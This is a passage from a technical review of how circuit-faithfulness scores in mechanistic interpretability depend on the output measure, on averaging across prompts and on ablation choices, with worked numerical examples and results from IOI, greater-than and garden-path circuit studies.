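The meaning of a reported score depends on the output measure. A score of 90% corresponds to Δ = 3.2 if the measure is the logit difference, 2.0 if it is probability, 0.7 if it is log probability and 0.5 if it is KL divergence. The right name is about 25 times as probable as the wrong one at Δ = 3.2, but less than twice as probable at Δ = 0.5.

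Probability can give a partly successful patch a lower score than log probability does. If the right token stays improbable in every run, its probability grows roughly as the exponential of its logit. When the logit has fallen by 4 and a patch restores 2 of that, the patch recovers (e² − 1)/(e⁴ − 1), or about 12%, of the lost probability, compared with about 50% of the lost log probability.

### What the logit difference misses

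The logit difference uses only two of the tens of thousands of tokens a real model chooses from. Suppose that Mary's logit is 15, John's is 11 and that of "the" is 13, and that all other tokens have negligible probability. Mary's probability is then 87%. If an ablation lowers both names' logits by 5, the logit difference is still 4 and the recovery score is still 100%, but "the" is now the top prediction and Mary's probability is 5%. In practice too, the logit difference can be large when the right answer's probability is only moderate. On the factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85, or odds of more than 900 to 1 over the chosen wrong answer, while the right answer's average probability was 49%.

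Logit difference ignores components that raise both logits equally, which is often what the researcher wants. Zhang and Nanda would not include a head in the IOI circuit if it raises the logits of all names, because it doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Someone who wants to know why the model predicts a name at all needs a different measure.

The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer became less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, because the corrupted model strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that only damages the model, pushing its output towards a uniform distribution, will improve the logit difference. With reference logit differences of 4 and −4, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have Δ = 0 and score 50%. It would score about −2% on probability and about −170% on log probability. Looking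 at the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately shows whether this has happened.

The logit difference is harder to define for tasks with many right answers. In the greater-than task, a span of years that starts in 1741 has 58 right endings (42 to 99) and 42 wrong ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that one can't simply subtract the sum of the wrong logits from the sum of the right ones. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but raises this difference by 16. If the added constant varies between runs, it won't cancel in R. Using the mean of each group instead of the sum fixes this, but a very unlikely year then counts as much as the most likely one. Hanna and colleagues instead use the difference between the total probabilities of the right and wrong endings. Another option is the logarithm of the ratio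 of these total probabilities, which is unaffected by added constants and equals the ordinary logit difference when each group has one token.

When a country name spans several tokens, Zhang and colleagues use only the first token as the answer, following the original task releases. The logit difference then compares only the first tokens of the two names, so it is always zero for two countries whose names start with the same token.

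### What probability, log probability and accuracy miss

Probability and log probability both saturate when the model strongly favours the right answer, so a component can add a lot to that answer's logit with little effect on either. When the answer is unlikely, log probability is still informative, but probability flattens near zero, which can hide components that suppress the right answer.

In a task with two candidate names, neither probability nor KL divergence separates which name the model predicts from whether it predicts a name at all. Raising the logits of both names takes probability from all other tokens, so the correct name becomes more probable. Its probability can also rise because competing logits fall, which may involve a different mechanism from a rise in its own logit.

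Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another. In the two-answer example, it would be 0% at Δ = −2 and 100% at both Δ = 2 and Δ = 6. Suppose five heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −5. Restoring two heads leaves accuracy at 0%, and restoring a third raises it to 100%, so whichever head the researcher restores third appears responsible for the entire improvement.

Heimersheim and Nanda show these effects in a patching experiment with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability, and the log probability then levelled off. The rank of the right answer changed only around layer 15, when the answer overtook the last tokens ranked above it. They recommend continuous measures for exploring what components do, but consider accuracy suitable for testing a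 finished circuit, because the aim is often to find out whether the model answers correctly.

### What KL divergence includes

KL divergence covers the model's whole output distribution, so the researcher doesn't have to name a right or wrong answer. It can be used for any next-token prediction, including tasks where the logit difference is awkward to use. It also detects the change in the earlier example, where "the" overtook "Mary" as the top prediction.

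KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the clean model gives Mary 50%, "the" 40% and "a" 10%, ignoring John's tiny share. A circuit that keeps both names' probabilities but swaps those of "the" and "a" has a KL divergence of 0.3 × ln 4, or 0.42 nats, even though its logit difference between Mary and John is the same as the clean model's. This is a realistic concern for IOI, because GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only about a half.

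*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) measured the hand-made IOI circuit by both logit difference and KL divergence. The circuit's logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11, and its KL divergence from the model was 0.44 nats. The KL divergence doesn't show how much of the error concerns the names and how much concerns everything else. Converting it to a percentage also requires the corrupted run's divergence.

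### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of measure affects which parts of a model look important. They corrupted prompts by replacing key words with similar ones or by adding noise to the key words' embeddings. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs and scored the results by logit difference, probability and KL divergence. The tasks were factual recall, indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, docstring completion and simple arithmetic, in models of up to six billion parameters.

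Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower paired with one about a temple in Kyoto. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact in its middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs five layers at a time at every token, then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With word replacement, the ratio was 4.33 on probability and 1.22 on logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 on probability and 0.77 on logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect on probability but the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference. The evidence for the last token is therefore much stronger on probability.

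The IOI experiment replaced the second "John" with "Mary", restored one attention head at a time over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. All three measures found the same five helpful heads. Logit difference and KL divergence also found heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero), which Wang and colleagues had identified as lowering the correct name's logit, but probability missed 11.10.

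The cause was that probability cannot fall below zero. The right name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, and restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. With noise instead of a swapped name, the right name's probability in the corrupted run was 0.13, which was high enough to detect both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both heads while the logit difference could still detect them.

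KL divergence also missed heads in another version of the experiment, which replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and kept the second "John". Logit difference detected all three Name Mover Heads and both suppressing heads. KL divergence detected the Name Movers but neither suppressing head, and probability detected one Name Mover.

The other tasks followed a similar pattern. On the greater-than task with word replacement, logit difference detected five heads and probability detected three of them. KL divergence detected four of the five, plus another head that appeared to hurt performance. On the docstring task, all three measures detected the two heads that move the right variable name to the output, but only logit difference also detected early heads acting at that name's position in the function definition. Detecting more heads doesn't necessarily make a measure better,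 because the detection rule depends on how widely each measure spreads the heads' scores.

The arithmetic experiments included a measure from Stolfo and colleagues that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. This measure peaked very sharply at certain layers of GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda attribute the peak to the small divisor. When the corrupted prompt contains different numbers, the right answer's probability is tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the differences between layers.

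They recommended logit difference because it controls for components that raise the logits of all names and can detect components that lower the logit of the correct name. They advised against probability and considered KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda later suggested calculating several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where they disagree. They expect the choice to matter less for a finished circuit, where all the measures should agree on whether it works. However, two measures can both indicate that a circuit works while giving scores of 75% and 98%, and all the measures can give the worse of two circuits a better score.

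### The case for KL divergence in automated searches

Measuring a circuit someone has already found is different from using the measure to search for one. A search exploits whatever raises its score. Conmy and colleagues developed a search called ACDC, which starts with all of a model's connections and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal through each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection for good if

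KL(model, circuit without the connection) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

If the search maximizes the logit difference instead, it will delete any connection that lowers the logit difference, and can end up with a circuit that does the task better than the model does. In Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments, some circuits with few connections reached logit differences above 15. They also considered having the search match the model's logit difference, but found this unstable. In one run of a modified early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Whether such a search deletes a component depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's at that point, and therefore on the order in which the search tries components. Minimizing KL divergence doesn't conflict with matching the model, because the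 divergence is lowest when the two output distributions are identical.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested how well searches using each measure separated the connections in circuits that researchers had found by hand from all other connections. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the IOI task, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. On the greater-than task, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the difference in probabilities. These results are fairly strong evidence for KL divergence, especially since the researchers had used the other measures to find the circuits.

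KL divergence didn't do better in every search. A method that ranks components by gradients scored 0.836 on IOI with logit difference and 0.789 with KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues also describe docstrings as an exception where KL divergence worked less well, although ACDC's summary scores for that task were almost tied, at 0.982 for KL divergence and 0.972 for logit difference. They call KL divergence "the least flawed" of the measures they tried.

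KL divergence causes a problem for fast approximate searches. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of corrupting each connection from the gradient of the measure on the clean run, instead of testing connections one by one. KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient is zero and every connection appears to have no effect. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by averaging gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, usually five. The blended runs differ from the clean one, so their gradients aren't zero.

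Hanna and colleagues then scored each circuit on its task's own measure, regardless of which measure had guided the search. On hypernymy, where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", the blended method with KL divergence found a circuit of up to 2,000 connections that fully recovered GPT-2 small's performance. The original gradient method, which used the difference in probabilities, recovered about half with the same number of connections. They caution that the first circuit might have reached full recovery by leaving out heads that normally hurt performance. Searching with KL divergence doesn't rule this out when the reported score comes from a different measure.

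### Numerical errors in KL divergence

Two papers from 2026 describe cases where the computed KL divergence is wrong. A softmax probability is never exactly zero in theory, but computers round very small numbers down to zero, which is called underflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a token's logit is more than about 100 below the largest one. If the circuit's probability for a token becomes zero while the model's doesn't, the formula divides by zero and the KL divergence is infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found infinite values with Pythia-160M and reports that underflow also occurred in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper therefore presents its main results with differences in logits and probabilities. The KL experiments that did run led to qualitatively similar conclusions.

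*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite extreme, where two distributions are almost identical. When the difference between them is small, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that difference. Standard code in PyTorch, the software library most of this research uses, calculates the divergence by adding much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so rounding errors can even make the result negative. In 32-bit arithmetic, each term has a rounding error of around 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the two-answer example, changing a clean logit difference of 4 by 0.001 gives a true KL divergence of about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which would be lost in those errors.

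This happens constantly in searches because most connections barely affect the output. Yang and colleagues ablated connections one at a time and compared the standard KL scores with 64-bit references, counting a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. In 32-bit arithmetic, thousands of scores were negative, and the share of wrong scores was 19% for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for greater-than in the same model and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

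However, the errors were mostly in scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were the same as in the reference every time. Conmy and colleagues report thresholds of 0.004 and 0.0575 for their IOI circuits, which are thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁶. Rounding error should affect whole-circuit scores even less, since the hand-made IOI circuit's divergence of 0.44 nats is millions of times larger than the error.

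Lower precision makes the problem worse. With 16-bit numbers, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 medium were correct. Setting negative values to zero, the usual advice, hides only the most obvious errors. Fixing the KL function isn't enough either if its inputs are probabilities that have already been rounded. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the divergence directly from the logits, using a formula that adds only non-negative terms. With this formula, none of the 32-bit scores were wrong, and 99.9% of the top 1,000 connections in the 16-bit GPT-2 medium test were correct.

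## Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually test a circuit on hundreds or thousands of prompts and report a single percentage. They can average the outputs over all prompts and calculate the percentage from those averages, or they can calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. The two methods can give very different results for the same runs.

### Ratio of averages and average of ratios

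For prompt i, let gᵢ be the gap between the upper and lower references, and let tᵢ be the part of the gap that the circuit recovers, m_test − m_low. With N prompts,

ratio of averages = (t₁ + … + t_N) / (g₁ + … + g_N)

average of ratios = (t₁/g₁ + … + t_N/g_N) / N

The first formula can use sums because dividing both of them by N changes nothing.

Suppose there are three prompts, all with a lower reference of 0. The full model's logit differences are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 2. The ratio of averages is 8/8.1, or 98.8%. The individual prompts' scores are 75%, 75% and 2,000%, so the average of ratios is 717% and the median is 75%.

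The 98.8% makes the circuit look nearly perfect, but its logit difference is off by at least 25% on every prompt. It is too low by 1 on each of two prompts and too high by 1.9 on the third, so the errors almost cancel. The 717% is far from the score on any prompt, and nearly all of it comes from the prompt where the model has almost no preference. The median matches the score on the two ordinary prompts but doesn't reflect the size of the error on the third, so it would still be 75% if the circuit's logit difference there were 200 instead of 2.

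The ratio of averages is an average of the per-prompt percentages, weighted by the size of each gap. The third prompt has a weight of 0.1/8.1, or 1.2%, compared with 1/3 in the average of ratios. It still contributes 25 of the 98.8 points because its percentage is so large. If the percentages are uncorrelated with the gaps, the two methods agree. If prompts with small gaps tend to have high percentages, the average of ratios is higher.

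Both methods are in use. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is a ratio of averages, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the same method with a measured lower reference. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the average of ratios. It studies how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns, with pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the".

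### Denominators close to zero

When a gap is close to zero, a tiny change in the model's output can greatly change the average of ratios. If the model's logit difference on the third prompt were −0.1 instead of 0.1, that prompt's score would go from 2,000% to −2,000%, and the average would fall from 717% to −617%. The ratio of averages would only change from 98.8% to 101.3%. GPT-2 small probably has a logit difference close to zero on some of the IOI sentences that Wang and colleagues generated, since it prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of them.

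Adding more prompts may not help, because a larger sample is more likely to include an even smaller gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave more broadly, points out that a ratio has no finite variance if its denominator could be zero, and that the calculated value shows no sign of this problem. The paper therefore reports a ratio only when the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, and prints the denominator beside it so that readers can see when a large percentage comes from a very small baseline.

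That rule suits the ratio of averages, which has only one denominator. This denominator can still be close to zero if the model gets many prompts wrong, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 4 and −3.9, and the circuit's values minus the lower reference are 3 and −2. The individual scores are 75% and 51%, but the ratio of averages is 0.5/0.05, or 1,000%.

Researchers can also exclude prompts with small gaps. Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model preferred animate nouns after one prompt and inanimate nouns after the other, so every gap was positive. They searched for circuits using 500 pairs with gaps above 0.5, but they also included pairs with smaller gaps in the evaluation. In a version of the task with named people and things as answers, newly found circuits averaged 102% or 103% in three models and 154% in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama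 average could come from a circuit that overshoots on most pairs, or from one that matches the model on most pairs and scores thousands of percent on a few.

In *Query Circuits*, the same problem remained after the researchers averaged the scores of their single-question circuits over a whole dataset. On IOI, these averages mostly stayed between 0% and 100%. On 152 astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they fluctuated widely as the circuits grew. The formula for the paper's distance-based score is

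1 − min(|1 − R|, 1)

This score is always between 0 and 1, so changing one prompt's result can't change the average over N prompts by more than 1/N. In the three-prompt example, the scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which average to 0.5. However, the score no longer distinguishes between errors larger than the gap. The circuit would get 0 on the third prompt whether its logit difference was 0.3 or 30.

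### How much the IOI score varies

Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's score as both the average of the per-prompt percentages and the ratio of averages, with zero as the lower reference. The average of percentages was substantially higher. By the weighting argument above, the circuit must have tended to score higher on prompts where the full model's logit difference was smaller.

Scores on some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 would score 20,000% if the model's own logit difference were 0.015. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also varied, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points.

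The scores also depended on the order of the names. In an ABBA prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", the right answer (A) comes before the repeated name (B). The BABA version starts "When John and Mary". The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts under both the ratio of averages and the average of ratios.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that scores should vary little across a task's prompts if the circuit describes how the model does the task. If scores vary widely, the circuit may be partly tuned so that very high and very low scores balance out. They recommend evaluating circuits in the worst case as well as on average.

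### The case that the spread is mostly harmless

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of this variation comes from the normalization, not from defects in the circuits. They measure unfaithfulness, defined as

U = |1 − R| = |m_test − m_high| / |m_high − m_low|

A value of 0 means the circuit matches the model, and a value of 1 means the circuit's error is as large as the gap.

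Scores can vary greatly between prompts even when each prompt has its own circuit. The researchers tested this to rule out the explanation that a circuit found by averaging over many prompts fits some of them better than others. For each prompt, they scored every connection in the model and built a circuit from roughly the same number of high-scoring connections. Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where they measured the difference between the probabilities of plural and singular verbs. With circuits of about 826 connections, unfaithfulness was low on most prompts but reached about 20 on one.

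On that prompt, unfaithfulness was only 0.267 with 31 connections, then rose to about 80 as the circuit grew, even though a larger circuit would be expected to match the model more closely. The researchers attribute this to scoring on one prompt, which tests the circuit at only one point. A small circuit can compute something quite different from the model and happen to give the same output there. A larger circuit may be closer to the model across all inputs but further from it on that prompt.

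The U value of 80 also requires a very small denominator. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's output can differ from the model's by at most 2, and the gap in the denominator must be at most 2/80 = 0.025.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher then compared unfaithfulness with the size of the gap across prompts. To reduce the noise from chance matches, they assigned each circuit the worst unfaithfulness measured at its size or any larger size. Unfaithfulness tended to be higher on prompts with small gaps, while the unnormalized error, |m_test − m_high|, tended to be larger on prompts with large gaps. Suppose a circuit's error is 0.05 on a prompt with a gap of 0.5, and only 0.02 on a prompt with a gap of 0.001. Its unfaithfulness is 0.1 on the first prompt and 20 on the second.

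Dividing by a small gap raises unfaithfulness only if the error doesn't shrink in proportion to the gap. The researchers found that it doesn't, and that this is because weak responses depend on more connections. Each connection's score estimates how much it contributes to the change in output as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. On prompts with small gaps, the scores were spread more evenly over many connections, so a circuit of a given size contained a smaller share of the total score. Circuits with a smaller share had higher unfaithfulness.

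In selective contribution scaling, the most important connections contribute much more when the model responds more strongly, while the rest contribute only slightly more. Suppose ten main connections each contribute 0.4 on a strong prompt, and a hundred minor ones each contribute 0.005. The total is 4.5, so a circuit containing only the main connections misses 0.5 and recovers 4.0/4.5, or 89%. On a weak prompt, the main connections contribute 0.04 each and the minor ones still contribute 0.005. The circuit again misses 0.5, but the total is now 0.9, so it recovers only 0.4/0.9, or 44%.

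If all the connections push the output in the same direction, leaving some out can't produce an unfaithfulness above 1. A value of 80 requires contributions that almost cancel in the full model. If each minor connection in the weak case contributed −0.0039 instead, the full model's total would be 0.01 and the circuit would score 4,000%. Its unnormalized error would be only 0.39.

The researchers repeated these comparisons for subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, over a range of circuit sizes. The trends mostly held, although many of the correlations weren't statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to templates on which nearly every circuit was faithful. The exception was greater-than, where the unnormalized error first rose with the gap and then fell. For that comparison, they dropped prompts in the top 30% of each template's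 range of gaps. The trends also held without the worst-case adjustment, though with more noise. They mostly held for circuits found by averaging over all the prompts of one template.

They therefore recommend the ratio of averages, partly because it is less sensitive to prompts with small gaps. They also argue that it matches most circuit searches, which average each connection's score over all prompts. However, the ratio of averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Adding up the absolute errors before dividing by the sum of the gaps prevents this. In the three-prompt example, the absolute errors of 1, 1 and 1.9 add up to 3.9, so the score would be 1 − 3.9/8.1, or 52%, instead of 98.8%.

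### What small denominators leave unexplained

Small denominators convincingly explain the scores of tens of thousands of percent. These scores are poor evidence against the IOI circuit, because the circuit can get such a score when its logit difference favors the right name by a normal amount and the full model's is close to zero. For the same reason, a worst case measured in percentages would mostly pick out the prompts with the smallest denominators, so unnormalized error is a better measure for the worst-case test that Miller and colleagues recommend.

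The moderate spread is harder to dismiss, because a few extreme scores have almost no effect on the interquartile range. At GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, a range of 50 percentage points corresponds to about 1.8 in logit difference, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of about 6. Some of this spread could come from differences in the denominator, since the same error is a larger percentage of a denominator of 2 than of 5, but the correlations that Wu, Tonin and Cevher report don't show how much. Those correlations show that the unnormalized errors tend to be larger when the model responds strongly, not that the errors are small.

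Miller and colleagues again found large differences between prompts when they measured the docstring circuit by the probability it gave to the right answer, a metric with no denominator. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full model's probability presumably varies between prompts too, and a faithful circuit's probability should vary with it.

Scores can vary greatly across prompts even when researchers find a separate circuit for each one. The IOI circuit uses the same set of heads for every prompt, so a poor fit to some prompts could make the scores vary more. This is most likely when the prompts come from different templates.

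Small denominators probably don't explain the difference between ABBA and BABA prompts, because the difference also appears in the ratio of averages, where prompts with tiny gaps have little weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also think differences between templates matter. When they compared the circuits for individual subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They also found different circuits for different templates on IOI and greater-than, and they doubt that any one circuit can describe how a model does a task in every wording.

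In one example, the problem is visible without normalization. On a prompt where the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.120 in probability, the circuit found on that prompt favoured it by 0.072. A circuit found on a prompt from another template favoured the wrong form by 0.224. The two circuits were about the same size but shared only 13% of their combined connections.

Rai, Geva and Yao tested this more systematically in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. For each pair of variants, they scored both variants' circuits on the same test prompts with the same reference values. The gaps were therefore identical, so any difference in score had to come from the circuits' outputs. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit from the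 other variant scored lower by more than the estimated sampling noise.

Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 comparisons across three models. Only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. For IOI, where the variants included ABBA and BABA, both transferred in 3 comparisons, only one in 14 and neither in 4. One-way transfer doesn't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms, since one circuit may contain everything the other variant needs and more. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms.

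Rai and colleagues also showed that a high score on a mixed dataset can come from a circuit that combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition problems scored 92% on addition but −17% on entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. A circuit found on entity binding scored 60% on that task and 12% on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks was no larger, but it scored 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both.

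## Scores above 100% and below zero

The formula for R doesn't confine scores to the range from 0% to 100%, because the test value can lie beyond either reference.

Suppose three components contribute +3, +2 and −1 to a logit difference of 4, and ablating a component simply removes its contribution, so the lower reference is 0. A circuit that keeps only the two components that promote the right answer has a logit difference of 5 and scores 5/4, or 125%. A circuit that keeps only the suppressor has a logit difference of −1 and scores −25%. (If the omitted contributions happen to cancel, a circuit scores exactly 100% despite the omissions.)

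By contrast, *Same Task, Different Circuits* describes this normalization as typically keeping scores between 0 and 1. Its own 30 circuits all scored between 80.3% and 94.6%, largely because the researchers took the smallest circuit that scored above 80%, and that rule will rarely select one that scores above 100%.

### Missing suppressors

The 125% circuit scores above 100% because it omits a component that pushes the output away from the right answer. Real models have such components too. In GPT-2 small, for example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the correct name's logit on the IOI task. The simplest check is to add the suspected component back and see whether the score falls towards 100%.

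Another check is to score the circuit's complement. If contributions add up, and the lower reference comes from ablating everything in the same way, the scores of the circuit and its complement sum to 100%. In the example they are 125% and −25%. A sum far from 100% means components change each other's contributions, so a missing suppressor can't be the whole explanation.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report one minus the complement's score, which they call "kill", to measure how much of the behaviour ablating the circuit removes. They compared several ways of ranking attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. The worst result for ranking heads by the size of their estimated effect was a kill of −0.07, averaged over circuits of up to about 25 heads, which means that ablating the heads ranked highest made the model slightly better at the task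 on average.

Ranking by size treats a strong suppressor as equal in importance to a strong promoter, which may explain the negative value. However, a method that used the sign of each effect also had a negative worst result, −0.03. Errors in the estimated effects could be part of the reason.

### The garden-path circuits

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, attribute a much larger overshoot to missing components. They studied garden-path sentences, which first suggest one grammatical structure and then turn out to have another. When a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" starts a new clause. A full stop or "was" similarly separates the two readings of "The guitarist knew the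 song".

Their circuits consisted of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. They kept every feature whose estimated effect on the model's preference between the two continuations was larger than 0.1 in either direction. The test also kept all features in the embeddings and the first layer, since the model can't do the task without detecting which words are present. The circuit for "guitarist" sentences had 155 features and scored 0.20, while the circuit for "politician" sentences had 65 features and scored 3.48. The smaller circuit therefore moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from its fully ablated value as the whole model did. (Hanna and Mueller describe this as over 300% higher than the full model, but 3.48 is 248% above 1.)

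They think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many of the features that favour the garden-path reading (the one with the comma). When they lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close.

This explanation is plausible, but the movement towards 1 is weak evidence for it, because a circuit that grows to include everything in the model must end at 1, whatever caused the overshoot. The score also doesn't show whether the circuit favoured "was" too strongly, which would mean the missing features favour the comma, or the reverse. Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios of individual sentences, with only 24 sentences of each type, so one or two small denominators could account for much of the 3.48.

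The same two sentence types gave scores of 0.07 and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, so "politician" sentences don't produce overshoot in every model.

Hanna and Mueller don't claim to have found the full mechanism, and their main conclusions don't depend on these scores. To test the features they could interpret, they changed them directly. For "politician" sentences, they switched on features that detect subjects, switched off features that detect objects, and adjusted those that detect the ends of clauses. This reversed Pythia's preference for the comma, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 8,000 such sentences.

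### Components that respond to the ablation

A circuit can also score above 100% because ablating the complement changes what the circuit's own components do. Suppose a primary head contributes 4 to the logit difference, and a backup head contributes nothing because a third component, which has no direct effect on the logit difference, suppresses it. If the circuit includes both heads but not the third component, the backup head becomes active and contributes 3. The logit difference rises from 4 to 7, so the score is 175%. The third component alone scores 0%, so the scores of the circuit and its complement sum to 175% instead of 100%.

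A researcher can check for this cause by repeating the test with the backup fixed at its activation from the intact run. In the example, this lowers the score to 100%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a similar technique to measure the importance of heads. When they patched groups of IOI heads without fixing anything else, the Name Movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When they also fixed varying sets of later components at their original activations, the Name Movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

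The final rescaling step can produce overshoot even if every component's output stays the same. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the stream that separates the two names has length 3, and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling reduces the part that separates the names to 3/5, or 0.6.

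If ablation reduces the signal to 2 and everything else to 1.5, the total length is 2.5 and the rescaled signal is 0.8. With a lower reference of 0, the score is 0.8/0.6, or 133%, even though the circuit has lost a third of the signal. Dividing by the intact run's length of 5 instead gives a rescaled signal of 0.4 and a score of 67%. Zero ablation is especially likely to cause this problem because it removes everything a component writes, while a resampled activation is usually about as large as the original.

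The best-known overshoot comes from Miller and colleagues, who tested the IOI circuit by its edges and found a median score well above 100%. They don't give a cause. A few prompts with small denominators can't explain it, because it is a median. Omitted suppressor heads are not an obvious explanation either, since Wang and colleagues' circuit already includes two of them, heads 10.7 and 11.10.

The node test and the edge test keep the same heads, but the edge test also cuts connections between those heads that aren't part of the proposed circuit. Cutting them raised the score, so on balance they must have been lowering the logit difference. For example, some of them may carry information that the two suppressor heads need. Restoring the connections in groups would show which ones matter, and holding the final rescaling fixed would show whether the rescaling contributes. Miller and colleagues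 believe that scores outside the usual range would have made the original researchers less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

### Replacement activations that favour an answer

Resample ablation can produce a score below zero because it can insert evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on a corrupted prompt whose right answer is the other name. A circuit that supplies a quarter of the signal contributes 1, and the rest of the model, running on activations from the corrupted prompt, contributes −3, so the total is −2. The circuit scores −50% if the lower reference is fixed at zero, but 25% if it is the measured value of −4.

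The interpretability benchmark *MIB* avoids this problem. It deliberately uses replacements that push the model towards a different answer, but it also uses them to measure the lower reference.

Replacement activations can also favour the right answer. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, the circuit contributes 3 and the replacement activations add 1.5. The measured logit difference is then 4.5, and a one-reference score is 112.5%. Repeating the test with several sets of replacement prompts shows whether the overshoot depends on which activations were used.

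This cause doesn't explain the −17% that Rai and colleagues reported when they tested an addition circuit on entity binding. They used activations from the same kind of counterfactual prompt for the test and the lower reference, except that the test kept the clean signal in 5% of the model's edges. Without the rest of the model, that signal must have pushed the answer further towards the wrong object.

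Changing the prompts within a task can also greatly reduce a score without making it negative. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found an entity-binding circuit using prompts that asked about the first object in a list. The circuit scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object.

### When the lower reference isn't the lowest value

The lower reference may not be the lowest value the model can produce, even when it is measured with the same ablation as the test. In the opening example, the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, but the suppressor alone gives −1. The problem can be worse if the test and the lower reference use different ablations.

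In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, to find an IOI circuit containing 70% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit scored 0.893 when they moved the complement towards its activations on the corrupted prompt, but −0.350 when they set the complement to zero.

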